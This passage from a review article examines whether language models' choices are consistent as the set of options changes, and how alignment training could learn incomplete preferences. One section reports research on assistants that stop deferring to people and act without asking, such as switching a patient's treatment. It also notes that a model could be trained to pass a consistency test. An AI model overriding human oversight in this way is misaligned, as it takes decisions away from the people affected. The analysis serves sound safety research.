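*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports, citing Itzhak and colleagues, that the effect also occurs in language models trained to follow instructions. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) compares a model's choices with and without a decoy, but its test accepts only one letter as an answer. A model could therefore switch its choice when the decoy is added even if both original options were acceptable to it all along.

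| What happens when the menu grows | Condition violated | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The odds between two options change | Independence | Luce's rule |
| An option becomes more likely | Regularity | Any fixed mixture of orderings |
| A rejected option becomes acceptable | Contraction | Coherence |

### Adding one label

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested independence on Jev, a commercial model that reads a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and made 299,463 calls to the model.

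The task was to label texts such as messages from bank customers. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a preliminary run. They asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third label. They measured the effect using the natural logarithm of the odds between the original two labels, on texts where both had a probability of at least 5 percent.

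| Added label | Typical shift in log-odds | Probability it received | Texts where the top label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 0.20–0.23 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random label from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Similar to the rival | 0.24–0.32 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 0.43–0.52 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

The shifts cover two sets of customer requests, and the last two columns cover only the banking messages. A shift of 0.20 changes the odds by a factor of 1.22, and one of 0.52 by a factor of 1.68. These figures exclude random variation between identical calls. The choices therefore violated independence for every kind of added label.

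Rajput and colleagues leave regularity to future work, but their results imply that Jev violates it too. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 70 percent and its rival has 30 percent. If adding an unrelated label shifts the log-odds between them by 0.20, either the correct label rises to about 74 percent or the rival rises to about 34 percent. The unrelated label takes only 0.1 percent, which is too little to offset either increase, so one of the original labels must become more likely, which cannot happen under a fixed mixture of orderings.

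Independence is also a more reasonable requirement here than in the choice between treatments, because each text has a correct label. If Jev's probabilities express how likely each label is to be correct, and only one label can be correct, then the ratio between two labels' probabilities should not depend on which other labels are listed. A longer list might sometimes clarify what a label means, but adding a news topic does little to clarify the difference between two banking requests.

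### Which changes violate contraction

Suppose Jev accepts only its top label. If the new label becomes the top one, the choices satisfy contraction, because the new label was not in the original pair. If the top label changes from one original label to the other, Jev accepts a label from the larger set that it rejected from the pair, which violates contraction.

Rajput and colleagues report only the total number of changes, but we can infer that most changes with the unrelated and random labels were reversals between the original two labels. A label needs at least a third of the probability to come first out of three, so one that receives 0.1 percent on average can come first on fewer than 1 percent of texts. The remaining changes, on roughly 5 percent of texts, are reversals. Random variation explains some of them, since the top label also changed in about 1 percent of identical calls.

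The same calculation is inconclusive for the paraphrase. It averaged 10.4 percent, so it could have come first on up to 31 percent of texts. All of the changes might therefore be harmless moves from the rival to its paraphrase.

Reversals were more common, at 14 to 16 percent, on texts where both original labels had a probability of at least 5 percent. They are less serious if Jev treats both labels as acceptable when their probabilities are close, because a reversal would then not violate contraction. We cannot tell from these data whether it does, since Jev returns probabilities and not a set of acceptable labels.

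### Duplicates and long lists

The paraphrase also tested how Jev treats duplicates. Before the researchers added it, the correct label had an average probability of 66 percent. Under Luce's rule, a duplicate of the rival would cut this to about 49 percent. If Jev treated the two versions of the rival as one label, the correct label would stay at 66 percent and the two versions would split the rest equally. With the paraphrase added, the correct label kept 64 percent, while the original rival got 24 percent and the paraphrase 12 percent. Jev came much closer to treating the two versions as one label than to following Luce's rule, although it usually gave the original wording more probability.

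The shifts grew as the list got longer. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, the typical shift was 1.02, enough to move a probability of 70 percent to about 46 or 86 percent. Accuracy fell from 85.3 to 81.4 percent. When the researchers drew as many of the extra options as possible from the same set of labels, the shift was 0.80 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

A user can avoid these shifts by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. Adding labels then changed the ratios between the "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 on the log scale. But picking the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, the yes/no method was 69.3 percent accurate, compared with 84.9 percent for choosing from the list.

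Another model, Kev-4B, scores every option separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. It nearly satisfied independence, but it also handled duplicates much as Luce's rule predicts, so adding a paraphrase of the rival took probability from the correct label. On difficult texts, its accuracy fell from 74.7 to 57.8 percent as the list grew to 255 mostly unrelated options, while Jev's fell from 72.9 to 62.7 percent. Independence makes probabilities comparable across lists, but it is a poor goal in itself because a model may need to compare the options with each other to choose well.

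### Pairs against the full menu

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, came closer to testing contraction. They studied Laya, a small open model that does the same kind of task as Jev. For each text, Laya compared the correct label with every other label, one at a time, and then chose from the full list of 12 or 24 labels.

If Laya accepts only its top label, two results violate contraction. One is that the correct label wins every pair but loses on the full menu to a label it beat. The other is that the correct label loses a pair but wins on the full menu. Together, these results occurred on 6 to 22 percent of menus. The true rate of violations could be higher, because Khan and colleagues did not compare the wrong labels with each other.

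Average accuracy hides most of these disagreements. On support tickets, the released version of Laya chose the correct label from 12 options 73.9 percent of the time, and the correct label won all its pairwise comparisons 74.8 percent of the time. Although these figures are close, choosing from the full menu and choosing in pairs gave different results on 16 percent of menus.

Part of the disagreement may come from the order of the options. Khan and colleagues also measured how often Laya's answer changed when they shuffled the same 12 labels.

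| Texts and version of Laya | Pairs and full menu disagree | Answer changes after a shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets, released | 16% | 12% |
| Support tickets, fine-tuned | 6% | 2% |
| Staff requests, released | 13% | 8% |
| Staff requests, fine-tuned | 9% | 8% |

The columns are not exactly comparable, because the first counts only disagreements about the correct label. Still, a model this sensitive to order would show many apparent violations even if menu length had no effect. Averaging the answers over several orders before comparing menus would give a cleaner test.

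### A third portfolio

Jev and Laya label texts, so their choices can be right or wrong. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) examines choices that depend on taste. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks, answering with a single letter. To test independence, Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the others.

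If the odds between the original two portfolios change by a factor of r, the independence index is 2/(1 + r). It equals 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they triple. The average index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Buchanan and Foster call independence the weakest of their six axioms, but in their results eleven of the twelve models scored lower on reflexivity, which requires a model to give two identical portfolios the same probability. A low reflexivity score has little bearing on coherence, because an agent choosing between identical portfolios may pick either one, even if it picks the first every time.

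A low independence score is also less serious than it looks, because a model with strong preferences can get one without changing which portfolio it favours. Suppose a model favours one portfolio over another by 1,500 to 1, and by 100 to 1 after a third is added. Its score is about 0.12, but its probability of choosing the favourite over the other original portfolio has fallen by less than one percentage point. Buchanan and Foster's training experiments fit this explanation. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but to express it with different strength. The version with the weakest preferences scored 0.95, and the one with the strongest scored 0.50. To test contraction, we would need to know how often adding the third portfolio changed which of the other two the model favoured, which the score does not measure.

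Training can also lower or raise the score. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama mainly to match a chosen attitude to risk, its independence index fell from 0.92 to 0.59 for one target and 0.36 for another. When they also penalised changes in the odds after a worse portfolio appeared, the scores were 0.80 and 0.95. A developer could therefore train a model to pass a test of independence without learning whether its original preferences were coherent.

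The completeness index is the probability that the model's answer is one of the letters on the menu, so it does not measure completeness in the usual sense. A medical assistant that tossed a coin between A+ and B would score a perfect 1 because it would always name one of them, even though it could not rank them. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 0.76, but a model can lose points just by starting its answer with a formatting mark.

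Buchanan and Foster's data on position are more informative about whether models can rank the portfolios. They showed seven open-weight models the same pairs in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

| Type of pair | Same position picked in both orders |
|---|---|
| One portfolio has a higher return and less risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
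| Both have about the same fitted utility | 42% |

The models may have picked by position because they could not rank the portfolios or because the portfolios were nearly equal. A small improvement test could help distinguish these explanations, as with GPT-4o's choice between money and a car.

### Judges with a third response

A model that judges other models' answers may also change its verdict when the set of answers changes. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama 3 models rank three responses to the same prompt. They then replaced the third response and checked whether the judge reversed its ranking of the first two.

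When the third response was listed last, the 8-billion-parameter judge reversed its ranking in 10.5 percent of samples and the 70-billion-parameter judge in 7.1 percent. When it was listed first, the rates rose to 17.0 and 13.5 percent. The other two responses stayed in the same order in both cases, so a change in their order cannot explain the reversals.

A reversal does not always violate contraction. If a judge puts response x first on one menu and response y first on the other, it must violate contraction on one of the menus if it would accept only one response from the pair {x, y}, but it need not if it would accept both. If the third response comes first on both menus, the judge chooses neither x nor y, so their order does not matter for contraction. Tripathi and colleagues do not separate these cases, and they did not ask the judges to choose between x and y alone.

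Like the diner who switches to steak, a judge can have a good reason to change its choice. If the new response correctly solves a mathematics problem, it may reveal a mistake in x that the judge did not detect before. If that explains the change, which third response is added should make little difference to a judge that had the correct solution from the start.

### Asking for every acceptable option

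All of these studies record a single choice, a ranking or a set of probabilities, so identifying violations of contraction requires assuming that a model accepts only its top choice. Gerasimou's gift-card experiment avoided this assumption by letting people select as many cards as they liked from each menu. No published experiment appears to have asked language models for every acceptable option, both from pairs and from the larger menus that contain them.

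Such an experiment would take little effort, because the treatments A, A+, M and B form only eleven menus: six pairs and five larger sets. A researcher could present these in many different orders and ask which treatments the model would be willing to recommend. If the model rejected M from {A, M} but accepted it from {A, M, B}, it would violate contraction whatever else it accepted. If it accepted both options from every pair of A, M and B but rejected M from the triple, it would violate expansion. A coherent agent with the two original utilities also violates expansion in this way. Current tests would probably record both patterns as sensitivity to the menu.

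The main difficulty is that a model might list every treatment to avoid taking a side, or name only one out of habit. The researcher could detect the first problem using the menus that contain both A and A+, because the model should leave A off its list whenever A+ is available. To detect the second, the researcher could ask the model many times to pick just one treatment from the same menu. If it often picked treatments it had left off its list, the list would not be a reliable record of what it finds acceptable.

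## Learning incomplete preferences from human judgments

Developers could also ask people which options they find acceptable. But when they train language models, they usually ask people to pick one of two answers, the same forced choice that researchers give the models.

### How training turns picks into one score

The standard procedure has four steps.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same request.
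2. A person picks the better one.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts people's picks. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model.
4. Developers train the language model to write answers with higher scores.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common shortcut, skips the reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the language model is than a fixed reference model to produce it.

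At step 2, a person who cannot rank the two answers has to pick one anyway. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the person is allowed to decline, developers often discard the pair. Keeping the pair would not solve the problem, because the reward model gives each answer one number, so it can only rank the two answers or treat them as equal.

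Step 4 can then turn a slight majority into a strong preference. Suppose 100 people find two answers incomparable, and 55 of them happen to pick the first. The reward model learns a score gap of about 0.2. A language model trained hard enough on that score could give the first answer nearly every time.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) conclude that learning a reward is suitable only for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against each other. For other tasks, they suggest representations that can leave some pairs of options unranked, such as several utility functions, ranges of utility or partial orders.

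### How a rational person can look unreliable

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that forced answers may also affect whether an AI system lets people oversee it. The paper builds on a game by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. An assistant has found a new option that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the option, do nothing, or defer to a person, who decides whether to carry it out. The assistant's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it learns from the person's earlier choices.

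For a person with one utility function, they prove when deferring is the best action:

| | Assistant is certain of the person's utility | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person always chooses the better option | As good as the best alternative | Always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Never optimal | Depends on the case |

An assistant that already knows which option is better gains nothing by asking someone who might choose the worse one. If the assistant is unsure, the person's knowledge may be worth the risk that they choose wrongly.

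Now suppose the person makes no mistakes but has two utilities. When forced to choose, they combine these into wu₁ + (1 − w)u₂, where the weight w varies slightly between occasions around an average t. Benavoli and colleagues draw w from a beta distribution, which keeps it between 0 and 1, with a strength parameter s that makes w vary less as it grows. Let d₁ and d₂ be the advantages of x over y on the two utilities. They prove that if s is large,

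P(x over y) ≈ Φ((t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂) / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|)), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

This is Thurstone's model, except that the amount of noise depends on the pair. The noise tends to be largest when the two utilities favour different options.

For example, suppose a patient has the utilities u₁ and u₂ from the earlier treatment example, with t = 0.8 and s = 100. Under the formula, the patient will pick A over B about 27 percent of the time. An assistant that is certain the patient's utility is 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂ values A at 13.16 and B at 13.23, so it treats every choice of A as a mistake. If the patient is on A, the assistant will switch them to B without asking, although the patient finds both treatments acceptable.

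Forced answers have this effect only if the assistant also ignores its own uncertainty. Standard reward models nearly do this when they give each response a single estimate. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who each gave 30 noisy answers. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Even rough representations of uncertainty led to decisions close to those of the most accurate method.

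The formula also assumes that the weight barely varies. One extra year would be enough to make this patient pick A+ over B almost every time. The formula would fit people with a wider range of indecision less well, but they could look even less reliable. Benavoli and colleagues note that other ways of choosing between incomparable options also make a rational person appear to err.

Their remedy is to let people say that options are incomparable, learn several utilities, and have the assistant reject an action only if another is better on all of them. They state that deferring to a rational person is then never dominated, meaning that no other action is better on every utility.

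This guarantee is weaker than the original one. In the model, people keep the status quo unless the new option is better on every utility. If A is the status quo and B the new option, deferring leads to A and acting leads to B. Neither action dominates the other, so the rule allows the assistant to switch the patient to B without asking. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant takes no action in such cases, but that is an additional rule.

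The guarantee also seems to fail when the assistant is uncertain. Suppose the new option's advantage on each of two utilities independently follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Acting gains an average of 1 on each utility, while deferring gains only about 0.91, because the person refuses any option that is worse on either utility, even if it is much better on the other. An assistant that compares averages would therefore act without asking. To preserve oversight, developers would have to give asking some value of its own or forbid the assistant to settle such trade-offs alone.

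### Learning several utilities from accepted sets

This remedy requires learning several utilities that nobody has written down. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) shows how to learn them from menus on which people mark every option they accept.

1. **Collect the choices.** Each record contains a menu and the options the person accepted. The person does not have to say which accepted option is better than a rejected one. The model describes each option by its features, such as a laptop's speed and weight.
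2. **Assume several hidden utilities.** Each utility is an unknown function of the features. The model gives it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over functions that here makes similar options likely to have similar utilities.
3. **Apply an acceptance rule.** The person rejects an option if another option on the menu is better on every hidden utility, and otherwise accepts it.
4. **Allow for mistakes.** The closer two options are on a utility, the more likely the person is to misjudge which is better.
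5. **Update and predict.** The model estimates which utilities fit the records and how uncertain they are. It can then give the probability that the person will accept any particular set of options from a new menu.

For step 4, the probability that neither of two accepted options, x and y, beats the other is

1 − ∏ᵢ Φ((uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y))/σ) − ∏ᵢ Φ((uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(x))/σ),

where σ sets how often the person makes mistakes. The first product is the probability that x appears better on every utility, and the second is the same for y. With the patient's two utilities and σ = 1, the patient has a 69 percent chance of accepting both A and B. Another term gives the probability that at least one accepted option beats each rejected one. Longer menus make learning harder, because there are more options that could have beaten a rejected one.

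The number of utilities is also unknown. The researchers start with one and add more until the model's predictions of left-out choices stop improving. They estimate how well the model would have predicted each left-out choice by reweighting samples from a single fit, because refitting the model for every choice would be slow.

They tested this on artificial choices generated by two utilities. One menu had three options with utilities (1, 0), (0.54, −0.84) and (0, 1). The rule accepts the first and third and rejects the second, which is worse than the first on both utilities. From 50 menus of three options, the prediction score (higher is better) was −882 with one utility, −34 with two and −42 with three, so the method correctly chose two.

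The researchers then used five real datasets, including one on the roughness, strength and stretch of 3D-printed parts. They treated three measurements in each dataset as utilities and generated choices from pairs. Their model was 88 to 93 percent accurate. For comparison, they trained three forced-choice models on the same pairs, replacing each double acceptance with a single winner. The best of these was 83 to 93 percent accurate when the winner was the option that was better on two of the three measurements, and 74 to 84 percent accurate when a coin toss picked the winner. A forced-choice model did better than theirs on only one dataset.

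The choices in these tests came from the same rule the model assumes, so the results do not show how well the model would fit people. Some of the gap in the coin-toss comparison may also be unavoidable, because no model can predict a coin toss.

A more basic limitation is that choices from pairs determine what this acceptance rule selects from larger menus, so the model cannot represent E-admissible choice in general. If a coherent patient rejects the compromise treatment M only when A and B are both available, the model has to treat the rejection as a mistake. Benavoli and Azzimonti's tutorial includes a model that can fit this patient's choices, because it accepts whatever is best on at least one utility. Developers need choices from menus of three or more options to tell which of the two models fits.

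### Adding "incomparable" as an answer

Drago and colleagues keep the familiar pairwise questions but allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The options are sequences of actions by an AI system, such as two ways of driving a route, where speed may conflict with safety. Each answer gets a score based on the first option's advantages over the second on d objectives:

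| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | Half the sum of the advantages |
| Second is better | Minus half the sum of the advantages |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ × √d × standard deviation of the advantages |

The probability of each answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The standard deviation is large when an option does much better on one objective than on another, which makes the answer "incomparable" more likely. The treatments illustrate this, with objectives u₁ and u₂, α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1.

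| Question | First is better | Second is better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3% | 21% | 14% | 62% |
| A+ or B | 6% | 11% | 13% | 70% |
| A+ or A | 35% | 11% | 32% | 22% |

After A improves to A+, "incomparable" is still the most likely answer when A+ is compared with B, so the model can represent the pattern that the small improvement test is designed to detect.

The extra answer makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any model that behaves sensibly in extreme cases has a non-convex loss function, so training can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. More data shrinks one part of their error bound, but another part remains and grows with the share of incomparable pairs.

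The objectives may also be impossible to identify from the answers. Suppose γ = 1 and one option is better than another by 10 on the first objective and by 1 on the second. The model predicts the same answers if γ = 0.5 and the option is better by 14.5 on the first objective but worse by 3.5 on the second. The objectives agree in the first case and conflict in the second. The same rescaling works for every pair, so asking more questions would not show which case is correct. With three or more objectives, infinitely many other sets of objectives also fit the answers.

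Drago and colleagues respond by fixing γ at a high value, which makes the estimated conflicts smaller. For two objectives, they prove that any behavior that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones, though the method may miss other acceptable behaviors. For three objectives, some of the guarantees are approximate. The results assume that developers know the number of objectives, and they are theoretical apart from an illustration in a simple grid world.

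The behavior that maximises the sum of the objectives is always recoverable, but this is reassuring only if people would accept the sum as a compromise.

### Training on partial orders

Another approach trains only on clear comparisons. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) applies it to language models that write programs. Suppose program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 3, and program 3 passes only test 1. Program 1 is better than program 3 because it passes the same test and one more. Program 2 is not comparable with either. The three treatments have the same structure, with A+ as program 1, B as program 2 and A as program 3.

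Three complete rankings fit this information: 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 2, 1, 3. The method gives each program a score s, as in DPO, and calculates the probability of each ranking by applying Luce's rule repeatedly, first to choose the best program and then to choose the best of those left. Training raises the total probability of the three rankings, which is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃)).

Program 2's score cancels out, so training does not push it above or below the others. Counting the tests passed would have placed program 1 above program 2. Treating the unranked pairs as ties would have made all three equal and hidden the improvement from program 3 to program 1.

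In a simple programming task, the method reached a 90 percent chance of writing a fully correct program after about 100,000 attempts in every run. A model rewarded only for fully correct programs never reached that level in 512,000 attempts. Rewarding the share of tests passed worked in three of five runs on two versions of the task and in one of five on the third. On that third version, programs written under this reward still had only a 0.03 percent chance of passing one particular test after 153,600 attempts, although they passed 98 percent of the tests on average.

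The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks, as these rates of meeting every requirement show:

| Task | Partial orders | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP programming, smaller model | 44.7% | 42.5% |
| MBPP programming, larger model | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| APPS programming | 25.9% | 24.3% |
| IFM5 instructions | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| MulDimIF instructions | 90.1% | 89.7% |

Some of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. The method also learns nothing from a group of answers in which none is better than another.

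The partial orders here came from automatic tests. The same calculation would work with human judgments, but human values may conflict in a way that tests do not. A program can eventually pass every test, which removes the trade-off, whereas a patient may never be offered a treatment that is best for both length and quality of life. The method also does not teach a system to recognise when two answers are incomparable. Unranked pairs provide no training signal, but the trained model still scores every answer and may strongly favour one answer in such a pair.

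### Whether an optimiser can recognise a hard choice

Wang argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot tell incomparable options from equal ones. Given any two options, a system that adds up weighted objectives either ranks one above the other or scores them as equal. Pareto optimisation instead lists every option for which a gain on one objective would require a loss on another.

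Suppose one person considers three apples and four oranges exactly as good as one apple and seven oranges, while another person cannot rank the two bundles. Both bundles appear on the Pareto list for either person. The list can also include options that are easy to rank. For example, if a system's objectives include both preventing genocide and eating cake, the list may include an option that offers only cake.

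The argument seems right when each utility in the set is a separate objective, such as the number of apples. It does not apply if each utility is a complete and permissible way of weighing the objectives. No permissible weighting would put cake ahead of preventing genocide. On this reading, the person who considers the bundles equal has one utility, and the person who cannot rank them has several. An extra orange would settle the choice for the first person but might not for the second.

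Wang proposes a remedy along these lines, in which an AI system would contain several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The system prefers an option if every model scores it highest, is indifferent if every model scores the options equally, and faces a hard choice if the models' rankings differ. Developers could build this version of the representation by a set of utilities, but Wang presents it as a concept and has not tested it.

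Obtaining the weightings is difficult. Developers could train several reward models on the same forced answers, but these might disagree only because their errors differ. More data should reduce disagreement caused by error, but not disagreement between weightings that are all permissible. Wang requires each reward model to be an acceptable way of weighing the objectives, not a guess at the one correct way.

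Asking people directly may not work well either. Wang doubts that most people can reliably tell incomparability from equality or uncertainty, and objects that a few experts would not be representative. This is a serious problem for the four-answer method, which depends on people using "equal" and "incomparable" correctly. The Gaussian-process model avoids the problem by assuming that no two options are exactly equal, so it treats every double acceptance as incomparability. Developers could instead let people answer "either" and apply the small improvement test by adding slightly improved options to some menus. People would then only have to say what they would accept.

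### What to do with several acceptable options

A system that has correctly identified A and B as acceptable must still decide what to do next. Wang considers three possibilities: the system could ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or revise its objectives until it prefers one option. The system could also report both options and leave the choice open.

Reporting the undominated options suits decisions that are important and not urgent. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. They showed how the policies traded deaths against regional differences in access, and left the choice among the undominated ones to policymakers. A medical assistant could do the same by telling the patient that treatment A offers five more years and treatment B a better quality of life. This tells the patient more than a recommendation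 would, though the assistant may need to narrow a long list further.

Asking the patient is similar, but it works badly if the question is another forced choice. A patient who cannot rank the treatments should be able to say so. Time to think might help even a patient who already has all the relevant facts. Wang argues that people can resolve hard choices by reconsidering their priorities, so a later answer may express a new preference rather than one the patient had all along.

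Questions also take time, so a self-driving car cannot hand control to its passenger whenever speed and comfort conflict. But developers should be careful about penalising questions in training. For the game with one utility, Benavoli and colleagues show that if sending a message reduces the payoff, an assistant that is certain of the person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

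Picking arbitrarily is reasonable when the stakes are low or there is no time to ask. Wang considers it entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, but often not for a choice that could change someone's life. How the system picks also matters when it makes the same choice many times. If a hospital's assistant always chose the treatment that added more years, it would in effect apply u₁ to every patient. Randomising would avoid this bias, but similar patients would receive different treatments for no medical reason. In a series of related choices, the system also has to keep track of what it has turned down, or it could end up with something worse than it started with.

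Letting the system revise its own objectives is the hardest option to justify. Wang suggests that this ability might matter if we want to hold AI systems accountable for their choices, since a random pick does not reflect the system's reasons. But a system that can change its priorities could drift from what people want, and its decisions would be harder to explain. People may also want to make some trade-offs themselves. For example, a patient has a much stronger claim than the system to choose between length and quality of life.

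Whichever approach developers take, they should record the whole set of acceptable options along with the final pick. If they keep only the pick and later use it as training data, an arbitrary choice will look like a preference.
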